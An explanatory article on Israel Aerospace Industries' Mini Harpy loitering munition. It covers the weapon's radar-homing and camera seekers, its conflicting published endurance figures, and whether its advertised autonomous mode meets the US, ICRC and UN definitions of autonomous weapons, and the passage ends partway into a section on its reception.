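# The Mini Harpy: an Israeli loitering munition that homes on radar signals and carries a camera

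## What is the Mini Harpy, and which weapons does it combine?

The Mini Harpy is a small armed drone that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), one of Israel's largest arms manufacturers, unveiled in February 2019. It is a loitering munition, which means it circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and explodes. An anti-radiation seeker detects radio emissions from radars and guides the weapon towards their source, while a day-and-night camera shows an operator what lies below. The Mini Harpy combines the radar homing of the Harpy with the camera of the Harop, both of which are older and larger IAI weapons.

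IAI still sells the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy. Singsit (2026), in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*, reported a partnership under which the American company Palladyne AI will build and market them for the US military. The Harpy is also a common example in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates them. Because the Mini Harpy is descended from the Harpy, it is worth looking closely at what it does on its own.

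### What a loitering munition does

The operator of an ordinary homing missile has usually chosen a specific ship or aircraft before firing, but a loitering munition can be launched before its target is chosen. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, places loitering munitions between guided missiles and armed drones. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack like a missile, but like a drone it can stay in the air and manoeuvre, and its crew sends it to an area where targets may be. After launch from a tube or canister, it unfolds its wings, flies to the area and searches, then dives if it finds a target. Most models blow themselves up if they find nothing, though some of the larger ones may be able to fly back.

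Boulanin and Verbruggen found that people operate the large majority of loitering munitions by remote control. A few, mostly weapons for attacking radars, can find, choose and attack targets on their own after launch.

A loitering munition has more time to find its target than a missile does. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares the original Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile. The HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while the Harpy could search for two and a half hours. Atherton likens the anti-radar loitering munition to an airborne mine, an explosive that reacts to whatever its sensors detect, but it can stay in place only as long as it can fly.

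### Why radars are hard to hit

The extra hours matter because air-defence crews turn on their radars as little as they can. A surface-to-air missile battery generally needs radar to find and track aircraft, but transmitting gives away the radar's position, and an anti-radiation missile such as the HARM follows the signal back to the antenna.

NATO ran into this in 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. In Air Force Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses* (1999), Major General Bruce Carlson, then the US Air Force's director of operational requirements, said that Iraqi crews in 1991 tended to leave their radars on, which gave pilots time to find and destroy them. Serb crews, he said, often waited until the last possible moment, transmitted briefly and shut down again. The HARM's designers had partly allowed for such shutdowns, since the missile keeps flying towards the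 radar's last known position after the signal stops.

It was not enough. McLaughlin, in *Hostile Airspace*, a short history for the US Air Force, counts 743 HARMs fired at the Serb defences, and adds that the Serbs launched as many missiles on the last day of the campaign as on the first. RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) likewise concludes that NATO never fully neutralised them. (SEAD stands for the suppression of enemy air defences: attacks that destroy radars and launchers or force them to stop working.)

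Limiting their radar use also hurt the Serbs. Their missiles guided poorly with less tracking time, and NATO used jammers and decoys, so they brought down only two aircraft in some 35,000 flights. But their batteries survived. "If they're not emitting, then you're not suppressing very much," Carlson said. NATO had to keep escorting its bombers long after its planners had expected to stop.

Russian radar crews in Ukraine learned the same habit. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, explains in RUSI's *Ukraine's pilots are flying high-risk 'wild weasel' missions* that Ukraine's HARMs destroyed a number of radars when they first arrived. After the Russians adapted, the missiles mostly forced crews to shut down and move. This opens a short window for other weapons to get through, but the radar survives and can transmit again.

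One remedy Carlson suggested in 1999 was a small loitering vehicle that would orbit the battlefield until a radar came on, and then attack the radar. The United States had already tried this with the Tacit Rainbow missile, but it proved too expensive and technically troublesome. Carlson thought the idea might be worth reconsidering if the price was low enough, because such weapons are only useful when an air force launches tens or hundreds of them in advance. IAI had first tested such a weapon in 1989.

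### The Harpy

Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the Harpy to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces suppressed air defences very successfully with a mix of anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones. In the late 1980s IAI bought the designs of a loitering drone from the South African firm Kentron, and it first tested the Harpy in 1989. Germany, Britain and the United States began similar projects in the early 1990s but later cancelled them, which left Israel to dominate the market. They cancelled partly because of cost and technical trouble, and partly because of unease about letting a weapon choose its targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

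The Harpy is a propeller-driven aircraft with delta wings, 2.7 metres long and 2.1 metres across. It weighs 135 kg according to FlightGlobal, including a warhead of up to 32 kg according to DefenseMirror's *IAI’s New Loitering Munition “Mini Harpy” Debuts at Aero India-2019* (2019). The first version could fly for two and a half hours. Palladyne AI now advertises missions of up to nine hours, the same figure that Boulanin and Verbruggen give for the updated Harpy NG.

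An attack runs roughly as follows. Before launch, the crew sets the area in which the Harpy may strike. The weapon flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, switches on its seeker and searches for radar signals. It may be programmed to rank targets, so that if the preferred kind of radar never comes on, it moves down the list. It then dives at the radar it has selected. Nobody has to know beforehand where the radar is, which IAI advertises as an advantage, or do anything after launch. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

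This is why people so often cite the Harpy as an early autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats as representative of the standard view, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Harpy fits this definition. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the person who launches such a weapon knows the area and the class of target, but not which radar it will hit. The Harpy's autonomy is narrow, though, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, stresses that it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission.

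### The Harop

The Harpy is useless against radars that stay off and against targets that emit no radar signal, such as tanks and supply depots. IAI developed the Harop to attack these targets. FlightGlobal describes it as a bigger, improved Harpy with a camera, which lets an operator select targets over a satellite link while the aircraft circles. It is 2.5 metres long, with a 3-metre folding wing and a 23 kg warhead. The version FlightGlobal described could fly for six hours. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives an endurance of nine hours and lists targets including command posts, tanks, air-defence systems and unmanned boats.

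The operator can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, and send the aircraft back to circling. The camera also makes it possible to attack targets that an anti-radiation seeker would not help find, such as a bus. Boulanin and Verbruggen give an example from April 2016, when Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, a runway and a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in control.

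When IAI launched a naval version of the Harop, it described the Harpy as autonomous and radar-homing and the Harop as camera-guided, with a "man in the loop", the company's phrase for an operator who takes part in the attack. But Boulanin and Verbruggen, drawing on trade-press reports, write that the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently only for attacks on air defences, in which it searches for radars much as the Harpy does.

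IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) presents the Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a radar-homing seeker and a camera seeker. If the Harop could already home on radars, the combination was less new than IAI suggests. But IAI's current Harop brochure lists only a camera seeker, so the trade press may have confused the Harop with the Harpy NG. Whether the Harop could home on radars is not clear from the published material.

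### The unveiling in February 2019

Sources give two dates for the Mini Harpy's debut. IAI announced the weapon on 18 February 2019, according to Lappin's report for the defence publisher Janes, *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. The first public display came on 20 February, the opening day of the Aero India air show in Bangalore, and UPI (2019) dated the unveiling to that day.

The announcement gave the Mini Harpy's weight as 45 kg, a third of the Harpy's. FlightGlobal's *AERO INDIA* placed it in IAI's range below the Harpy and Harop and above the Green Dragon, a smaller tactical munition. IAI lists several air forces as operators of the Harpy, whereas IAI (2019) offered the Mini Harpy to "field or marine units", meaning forces on the ground and at sea. IAI promoted it as a low-cost way for these units to gather their own intelligence and strike what they found without waiting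 for outside help.

In 2019, IAI named land vehicles, ships and helicopters as launch platforms for the Mini Harpy. Its 2025 brochure omits helicopters and mentions only a sealed canister on a ground or maritime platform.

Boaz Levy, then general manager of IAI's missile and space group, argued for the weapon by pointing to an age of "asymmetrical warfare" and to fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. A weapon that needs a precise reference point before launch tends to arrive after such a target has gone. A munition already circling overhead needs no reference point, and Levy said that it destroys the target "within seconds" of its appearance. The Serb radars posed the same problem, but Levy did not limit the argument to radars. It also applies to a rocket launcher that drives out of cover, fires and drives back in.

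Levy's central argument seems right, and Kosovo and Ukraine both support it, but "within seconds" is more of a sales line. IAI gives the Mini Harpy's speed as 200 knots, or about 100 metres a second, so it would take about fifty seconds to reach a radar five kilometres away. A crew that transmits for ten seconds will have shut down long before then, and a weapon with only an anti-radiation seeker would, much like a HARM, be flying towards where the signal used to be. Levy's argument still holds because the Mini Harpy also has a camera, and a radar vehicle stays visible after its crew stops transmitting.

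The munition also has to be overhead when the target shows itself. According to 2019 figures, the Mini Harpy could stay up for two hours, while its larger relatives can now stay up for nine. Its operators therefore need a fair idea of when and where the target will appear, or enough munitions to keep replacing the ones that run down. Carlson's point about price applies here as much as it did in 1999.

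The Mini Harpy's anti-radiation seeker is a passive receiver that detects signals from other radars, and the weapon carries no radar of its own. IAI's announcement mentions "radiation broadcast detection" and Levy praised the weapon's "beam detection", which a reader could easily take to mean that the drone sweeps the ground with a radar beam. Scharre and Horowitz explain that a passive sensor picks up noise, heat or electromagnetic signals that are already there, while an active one sends out a signal and looks for the return. A missile with an active radar can therefore find a silent ship by its echo, but the Mini Harpy has to use its camera to find a radar that has gone quiet.

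## How do the two seekers work together?

IAI's 2019 announcement describes in a few lines how the Mini Harpy launches, loiters, locks on and attacks. Later brochures and trade press articles add some detail, but don't describe the moment when the weapon switches from one seeker to the other.

### From launch to impact

The crew fires the munition from its canister, and an electric motor carries it to the area. The motor is very quiet, so people near the target get little warning. But batteries hold much less energy than the same weight of fuel, which is probably a large part of why the Mini Harpy cannot stay up for nine hours as its bigger relatives can.

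The Mini Harpy circles an area while its anti-radiation seeker scans for radar signals and its camera sends video to the operator. If a radar crew switches on its radar and leaves it on, the munition follows the signal and dives into the antenna at any angle from shallow to vertical.

The Mini Harpy's warhead is a shaped charge, which concentrates the explosion into a narrow jet that can pierce armour. The warhead weighs less than a third as much as the Harop's, so a near miss may do little damage. IAI's 2025 brochure advertises a circular error probable of under one metre, so half of the munitions should land within a metre of the aiming point. The brochure does not specify whether this figure applies to radar homing, camera guidance or both.

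If the radar shuts down while the munition is on its way, the anti-radiation seeker has no signal to follow. Army Recognition's *IAI’s Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025) gives the clearest public account of what happens next. The operator uses the camera, which sits on a swivelling mount, to find the silent radar by eye and attack it. The operator can also choose another target in the same battery, such as a missile launcher or a support vehicle.

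IAI has not published how the handover between the seekers works. The munition may point the camera at the source of the lost signal by itself, or the operator may have to search for it, and IAI does not say how long this takes. Army Recognition's account of this step is a sensible reading of the brochure, but it cites no source and is not evidence from a test. A mobile radar can drive away, so a camera already pointed at the right patch of ground when the signal stops is far more useful than one that has to scan several square kilometres.

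### What a signal shows and what an image shows

A radio emission shows that a transmitter is working and may show what kind it is. The War Zone's *Taiwan Shows Off Its Radar-Killing Kamikaze Drones* explains that weapons of this type generally wait for a preprogrammed electronic "fingerprint", a signal pattern that matches a known radar. But the signal does not show what is physically at the source or what stands next to it.

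Defenders can use decoys to fool a weapon that has only an anti-radiation seeker, because the seeker can't distinguish a good decoy from a real radar. Taiwan's state-owned arms developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology (NCSIST), makes a radar-hunting drone called the Chien Hsiang. *Taiwan Commits to Counter-Radar Drone* (Miller, 2022) reports that NCSIST also makes a decoy from the same airframe, which lures radar-seeking missiles and drones away from the real radars. An operator with a camera may notice that there is no radar truck where the signal comes from.

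The camera, by contrast, shows what stands in a place and what surrounds it, including any civilians, but not whether a radar works. A dummy or wrecked radar can look real from the air, although the heat camera may help because a running generator is warm. The camera also has to be pointing at the target, and camouflage or low cloud can block its view.

For this reason, IAI's claim in a 2023 press release that the combined seeker "allows detection and attack in severe weather conditions" is only partly convincing. It is plausible for a transmitting radar, because radio signals pass through cloud. If the radar is silent and the cloud is low, neither seeker can detect much unless the munition can fly below the cloud.

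The combination is most useful when the operator locates a possible target by its signal and then uses the camera to confirm what is there. The anti-radiation seeker is useful against more than large air-defence radars. In their joint announcement of the American partnership, Palladyne AI (2026) and IAI also list "Counter-UAS arrays", the equipment front-line troops use to detect and stop drones.

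### Abort and re-attack

The operator can call off an attack after it has begun. In 2019 IAI promised control "up to the last moment", and its later material lists "abort and re-attack". After an abort, the munition goes back to circling, as the Harop does, and can attack the same target again or a different one.

The camera lets the operator check what the radar seeker has found. If the Mini Harpy dives towards a signal and the video shows a decoy, or a radar parked beside an occupied house, the operator can break off the attack and keep the weapon, whereas an ordinary missile would be spent.

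"At any stage" cannot be literally true, because there must be some height below which the munition can no longer pull out of its dive. IAI does not publish that height. The abort order also needs a working data link to reach the munition. Climbing back up drains the battery, so each aborted dive leaves less flight time for another attempt.

IAI's current product page also lists battle damage assessment, which means checking what a strike has destroyed. The munition that made the strike cannot film the result because it has exploded. Airforce Technology explains that a second munition can send back pictures of the target after a Harop strike. The Mini Harpy presumably also needs a second munition for this. IAI's 2019 announcement advertised "multiple tools per area unit", which suggests that IAI expects customers to fly several at once.

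### How long can it wait?

IAI has published three sets of figures for the Mini Harpy, and they do not agree.

| Source | Weight | Warhead | Range | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAI, 2019 announcement | 45 kg | about 8 kg | 100 km | 2 hours |
| IAI, current product page | 50 kg | 7 kg | 100 km | at least 80 minutes |
| IAI, brochure marked 9.25 | 50 kg | 7 kg | 100 km | 1 hour |

Since 2019 the weapon has become heavier, its warhead has shrunk, and its advertised endurance has fallen by a third or a half. IAI does not explain the change, or why the product page and the brochure differ by at least twenty minutes on endurance when they agree on everything else in the table. One of them may leave out a reserve for the attack, or one may be out of date. Palladyne AI advertises "1–2 hr" and a warhead of 7 to 8 kg, which covers all three versions.

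The difference matters because endurance includes the flight to the target area. An earlier IAI brochure listed a loitering speed of 55 to 85 knots, or about 102 to 157 km/h. At those speeds, the munition takes 38 to 59 minutes to fly 100 km. The table below shows how long it could circle after flying 100 km or 50 km. In each range, the lower number is for 55 knots and the higher number is for 85.

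| Advertised endurance | Time left at 100 km | Time left at 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1–22 minutes | 31–41 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 21–42 minutes | 51–61 minutes |
| 2 hours | 61–82 minutes | 91–101 minutes |

These numbers are rough because they are based on the battery lasting equally long at both speeds, and flying faster normally uses more power. The munition could also fly out near its top speed of 200 knots and cover the 100 km in about 16 minutes, but IAI does not publish how much of the battery that would use.

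Even so, endurance determines how long the Mini Harpy can wait for a silent radar at the edge of its range. With two hours of endurance, it could stay overhead for more than an hour until the crew switched the radar on. It would have twenty minutes at best, and perhaps almost no time, if its endurance were one hour. A crew that suspected an attack could keep the radar off until the weapon's battery ran out.

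Keeping a munition overhead continuously would take many Mini Harpys. Covering a spot 100 km away for six hours at the faster speed would take 5 of them on the two-hour endurance figure, 9 on the 80-minute figure and 17 on the one-hour figure. This would be expensive, since IAI's drones are "not the cheapest throw-away drones", as Ben Wolff, Palladyne AI's chief executive, said in Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026).

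The crew on the ground has a problem too, since it may not know that anything is overhead. The Mini Harpy is quiet, and neither of its seekers sends out a signal that the crew could detect. If the crew cannot tell when the danger has passed, it may keep its radar off for much longer than twenty minutes. The radar survives, as in Kosovo, but the crew's missiles are of little use while it is off.

The camera matters more when endurance is short. Against a silent radar, the Harpy can only wait, though it can do so for hours. The Mini Harpy cannot wait long, but its operator can use the camera to search for the radar in the time available. If the one-hour figure is right, a unit attacking near the limit of the range would rely mainly on the camera to complete the attack.

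### Is it the only loitering munition with both seekers?

IAI has claimed for years that the Mini Harpy's combination of seekers is unique. In 2023 it called the Mini Harpy the only loitering munition with a "triple seeker", counting the day and night cameras separately. On its current product page, IAI calls it the "world's only" loitering munition with a dual seeker. Reports about IAI's own Harop and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang appear to contradict this.

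According to Airforce Technology, the Harop has an anti-radar homing system for targets that transmit and a camera for radars that have shut down. IAI advertises the same combination for the Mini Harpy. Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan's loitering munition spotted during military exercises* also describes two guidance modes for the Harop. Airforce Technology names no source, and Defence Blog cites the website Israel Defense rather than an IAI document.

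IAI's own material suggests otherwise. Like the 2025 Harop brochure, IAI's current Harop product page and 2023 press release mention only a camera seeker. The 2026 partnership announcement says the Mini Harpy combines the "respective seekers" of the Harpy and Harop, which would make little sense if the Harop already had both. An early version or a special order may have been different, but the Harop that IAI sells today does not seem to contradict the claim.

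The Chien Hsiang is a more serious challenge to IAI's claim. Miller writes that it can detect a radar's signal from up to 500 km away, then targets the radar with an EO/IR seeker and object-recognition software. StrategyPage (2022) describes sensors that identify radar signals and a video system that compares its footage with a library of images. If either account is right, IAI's claim is false, but neither cites an NCSIST document for the combination. Miller mentions a media event that NCSIST held in November 2022 but doesn't attribute the description of the seekers to it.

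The evidence from Taiwanese officials is less complete. According to The War Zone, Chi Li-ping, who headed NCSIST's aeronautical research division, said at the November 2022 event that if the drone loses the signal on its way to a target, it can loiter until the radar transmits again and then lock on. The Harpy does the same, and this approach suits an aircraft that can fly for five hours. Chi's reported remarks do not mention using a camera to find a silent radar.

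A video from Taiwan's defence ministry in August 2023 showed a Chien Hsiang with a swivelling camera in its nose. The War Zone's *Rare Look At Taiwan’s Chien Hsiang Kamikaze Drone In Action* infers that this version "could" still have an anti-radiation capability, with the seeker arranged differently. The Aviationist's *Taiwan’s Chien Hsiang Loitering Munition Will Debut in Annual Live-Fire Exercise* (2024) counts four variants, some with camera turrets and some without, and is also cautious about which carry radio sensors. Official sources therefore support radar homing on the Chien Hsiang and a camera on at least one version, but not clearly both on the same aircraft.

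No maker's document contradicts IAI's claim, so it stands for now, but the support for it is weak. The only companies vouching for it are IAI and its American partner, and neither has published a comparison with rival weapons. Wolff made a broader claim about the Harpy to Breaking Defense, saying that "nobody else in the world" has an anti-radiation capability for catching intermittent radars on an aircraft of that size. That seems to be wrong, because the Chien Hsiang is about as wide as the Harpy, and NCSIST built it to hunt radars and wait for them to come back on.

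## Does a person or the munition decide to strike?

IAI advertises two ways of operating the Mini Harpy. In one, an operator uses the data link to take part in the attack. IAI calls the other "fully autonomous" but does not explain what, if anything, a person does after launch. The difference matters more than it did for the Harpy, because a weapon with a camera could in principle attack things that emit no radar signal.

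### What IAI has said

IAI's 2019 announcement describes an attack without mentioning an operator. The munitions "loiter the sky until the threat is detected", then lock on and attack. In the next sentence, IAI promises operators control until the last moment. Together, these statements could describe either a weapon that waits for approval before it dives or one that dives by itself unless somebody objects. The announcement does not use the word "autonomous".

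IAI's current product page is more direct about autonomy, listing "Fully Autonomous & MITL capability" (MITL stands for man in the loop) as one of three highlights. IAI evidently regards the autonomous mode as a selling point. Further down, the page presents the two modes as alternatives, offering "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". The option might be a setting that the crew chooses before each mission or an extra that the customer orders. IAI does not specify which seeker the munition uses in autonomous mode.

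In its 2025 brochure, IAI advertises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving "targets of all types". It also lists a "Man in the Loop" whose purpose is "to avoid collateral damage". If the operator is there to protect civilians, an attack without an operator needs some other safeguard, but IAI doesn't name one.

These documents don't show that IAI has become more willing to call the Mini Harpy autonomous since 2019. The product page has no date, and neither the announcement nor the 2025 brochure uses the word "autonomous".

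Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, gives a narrower account in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), describing selectable modes that include "higher autonomy against radiating targets" and a man-in-the-loop mode. If the Mini Harpy can attack only radars autonomously, it works like a smaller Harpy in that mode. That is plausible because the weapon is descended from the Harpy, though IAI's documents contain no such limit. Mako also concludes that in Israeli systems of this kind the decision to use lethal force "remains entirely a human one". This is hard to reconcile with a mode that IAI lists as the alternative to having a human in the loop.

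### Three definitions

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Harpy meets this definition. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. A second computer program that checked the munition's choice would therefore not count as intervention.

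The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same test and also explains why it matters. After the user activates the weapon, a match between its surroundings and a "generalized target profile" triggers the strike, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where (ICRC, 2026).

The third definition comes from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026 the group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting,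 and engaging a target", where the engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The phrase about loss of life was a late addition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, did not have it in the definition. The chair of the talks appears to have ruled out the argument a maker could base on this phrase, that the definition excludes the Harpy because it attacks radars and not people. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that a system's intended purpose is irrelevant.

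The chair also distinguished between two kinds of target list. The people planning an attack can pick a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, or they can give the weapon a category of targets and let it choose among them. A weapon that chooses within a category still falls under the definition.

The definition is not binding. The ICRC (2026) had urged governments to keep the draft version of the paragraph as "a workable and principled definition" on which later rules could rest. But *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Meeting the definition also does not make a weapon unlawful. A legal study for a member of the German parliament, the Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle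 beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), starts from the position that lethal autonomous weapons do not in themselves breach international law.

### Applying the definitions mode by mode

People often call the Harpy autonomous but hesitate to say the same of most later loitering munitions. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 such weapons, Bode and Watts (2023) trace the difference to what triggers the attack. A sensor reading triggers the Harpy's, while makers advertise most later munitions as having an operator who watches over a two-way link, authorises the strike and can call it off. Because a person releases the force, Bode and Watts write, these systems "cannot neatly be classified" as autonomous weapons.

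A Mini Harpy that could attack only after an operator had approved the target would fall outside all three definitions, because the approval would count as human intervention.

If the operator can only abort, the Mini Harpy meets all three definitions, because it chooses a target, dives and completes the attack unless the operator intervenes. The operator may have little time to do so. At the advertised 200 knots, the munition covers its last kilometre in about ten seconds. In that time the operator would have to notice a mistake and send the abort order before the munition was too low to pull out.

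IAI's phrase "man in the loop" could refer to either of these two arrangements. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale, based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a person is "in the loop" when deliberating over a target or choosing one from a list. A person who only approves a target the system has already found, or has a limited time to veto it, is "on the loop". A company could truthfully call any of these a man in the loop.

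The difference between requiring an operator's approval and allowing a veto matters most when the data link fails. A munition that needs approval cannot attack without the link, but one that attacks unless told otherwise will carry on, and the operator can no longer stop it. Air-defence crews have good reason to jam the link, so this is a realistic possibility. IAI has not published what the Mini Harpy does when it loses contact.

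Without an operator, the Mini Harpy is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions, as is the Harpy. On the chair's understanding, loading a list of radar types before launch would not change this, because the munition would still select which radar to hit. Its seven-kilogram warhead can also kill a radar's crew.

A Mini Harpy that has the autonomous mode but flies with an operator who approves every strike is hard to classify. Bode and Watts classify a munition by how it is used, and call it an autonomous weapon when it operates with that function. The chair of the UN talks classified by capability: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." By that standard, a Mini Harpy with the autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon even if an operator approves every strike. This seems to be the more literal reading of the UN text, and the word "can" in the other two definitions also supports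 it. But under this reading, the label doesn't reliably show whether a person or the munition decided on a particular strike.

Antebi (2018), in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the Israeli delegation in Geneva rejected talk of weapons that "make decisions by themselves". In Israel's view, developers must consider the laws of war when designing a weapon, and the commander who uses it is responsible for using it lawfully.

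As with the Harpy, a commander would choose the area and the kind of radar before launching a fully autonomous Mini Harpy. But the munition's software would determine whether to destroy a particular radar at a particular moment, along with whatever was parked next to it. The commander can still be responsible for the strike, as with a minefield.

### Why a camera could widen the targets

The Harpy reacts only to radar emissions, and few civilian objects transmit like a missile battery's radar. Air-traffic and ships' radars also emit signals, but the seeker has some chance of distinguishing them from a battery's. The Harpy's target is usually military, though civilians may be nearby when it strikes.

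With a camera, the Mini Harpy is not limited to targets that emit radar signals. IAI advertises it against "emitting and non-emitting" targets, and a non-emitting target has to be recognised by its appearance. If the munition can do this without an operator, it could autonomously attack vehicles, launchers, boats and buildings, many of which are much harder than radars to tell from civilian objects.

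Bode and Watts draw on a legal distinction between objects that are military by nature and objects that become military only through their location, purpose or use. An armoured fighting vehicle is military by nature, and civilians are unlikely to be driving one, so programming a weapon to look for such vehicles may be reasonable. Bode and Watts give bridges as an example of the second kind. An ordinary lorry is another, since it may carry either missiles or flour.

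Better image recognition would solve only part of the problem. Bode and Watts cite a judgement from 2017 that most target-recognition software was "rather rudimentary" and reliable only for large, distinctive objects such as tanks and radar installations. Newer software may well have overcome these limits. But even a program that identifies lorries perfectly cannot determine from the image alone who is using one, which may be what makes the lorry a lawful target.

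The Mini Harpy specialises in attacking radars that switch off, and such a radar could lead to a mistaken strike if no operator were watching. If the signal stopped while the munition was on its way, a munition that could continue the search with its camera would have to work out which of several vehicles near the radar's last known position was the radar. If the radar had driven off and a civilian lorry had pulled in, the munition might choose the lorry.

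Distance and time add to the uncertainty. Bode and Watts worried about how much could change between launch and strike even for the anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions in their catalogue, which had ranges of 5 to 50 km. IAI gives the Mini Harpy a range of 100 km.

IAI has not clearly claimed that the Mini Harpy can choose targets by camera on its own, and neither the product page nor the brochure mentions target-recognition software. The worry that it can comes from combining "fully autonomous" on the product page with "targets of all types" in the brochure, and IAI may not have meant the two phrases to be read together.

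### How far the replies go

When the Mini Harpy is under operator control, a person can check the target through the camera and call off the strike, which probably makes it safer than its predecessor. This defense of the weapon doesn't apply to the fully autonomous mode, in which the munition would use the same camera to choose targets with nobody checking the picture.

An operator can be a weak check. Bode and Watts warn that people under stress tend to trust a system's output, and that soldiers near the front will be under a great deal of stress. The number of munitions per operator also matters. According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, one person can supervise up to four L-Spike munitions, made by IAI's Israeli competitor Rafael, but IAI gives no figure for the Mini Harpy.

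Another reply is that commanders limit the area and the time, because they choose where to send the munition and its battery lasts only an hour or two. Turkey's delegate made a similar argument in the UN talks, saying, according to the UN transcript, that the agreed text neither rules out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" nor requires constant direct control at every stage.

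How much such limits achieve depends on where the munition is used. In desert or open sea with no civilian traffic, a tight boundary could make an autonomous attack on vehicles or boats fairly predictable. In a town, a civilian lorry could arrive within an hour. Bode and Watts want limits on area and duration, but they also want to ban the use of autonomous loitering munitions in populated areas and limit automatic targeting to objects that are military by nature. An autonomous Mini Harpy would meet the condition about targets if it attacked only military radars, but not if it attacked "targets of all types".

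The remaining reply is that "automatic engagement" may mean only that the munition follows a target and steers into it after an operator has approved the attack. Arms makers use such language loosely. Mako notes that SkyStriker, a munition from the Israeli company Elbit, is described as "fully autonomous" in navigation and tracking, although the operator still decides whether to attack.

That could well explain why the brochure pairs automatic engagement with a man in the loop. It fits less well with the product page, which offers "fully autonomous" operation as an alternative to a man in the loop. IAI would have little reason to offer that choice if an operator had to approve every strike in both modes.

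The Mini Harpy can probably attack radars by itself but needs an operator to attack anything else, as Mako's description suggests. This fits the product page and requires only capabilities that IAI was already selling in the Harpy. Antebi likewise ties the autonomy of the Harpy and Harop family to sensors that home on radar signals. But this is an inference from related weapons, and the public documents don't rule out a Mini Harpy that picks out vehicles by camera on its own.

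### The Kargu-2

A maker's description of its weapon may be unreliable, as the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition made by STM, shows. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023), an article on the ICRC's law blog, recounts the dispute. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya appeared to describe the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it a year earlier to attack militias without human supervision.

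STM disagreed, insisting that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". But before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised the weapon as having "both autonomous and manual modes", along with image processing and deep learning, a technique by which software learns to recognise patterns from examples.

The comparison with the Kargu-2 is limited because IAI offers both modes on the same page and has not withdrawn either claim in its published material, and no UN panel has made a similar accusation about the Mini Harpy. But IAI, like STM, has a commercial reason to exaggerate its weapon's autonomy to buyers and a reputational reason to play it down afterwards. "Fully autonomous" on a sales page is therefore weak evidence of what the munition can do, and "man in the loop" is equally weak evidence of how an army will use it.

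It is also hard to tell from actual strikes whether a person or the munition made the decision. Antebi notes that some people consider the Armenian volunteers killed by a Harop in 2016 to be the first victims of a "killer robot", although outsiders don't know whether the weapon was operating autonomously. Bode and Watts write that it is unclear whether any army has fielded even the Harpy in an autonomous mode. An army can also have an autonomous mode and not use it. Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system can do much of its work automatically, but according to Antebi, Israel requires a person to approve each interception.

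Bode and Watts want governments to publish more about how operators control these weapons and how armies train the operators. For the Mini Harpy, most of the uncertainty is about whether the camera can select a target in fully autonomous mode and whether the munition attacks or breaks off when it loses its data link.

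## Who has bought it, and how has it been received?

Journalists who covered the Mini Harpy's launch in February 2019 had little information beyond IAI's announcement, and they disagreed about what kind of weapon it was. Lappin, writing for Janes, described radar homing combined with "man-in-the-loop electro-optical guidance". Keller (2019) called it a "loitering autonomous weapon" in *Israeli Mini Harpy loitering airborne weapon combines technologies from UAVs*, written for the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics. MilitaryLeak's *IAI Mini Harpy loitering munition* (2019) used the term "suicide drone".

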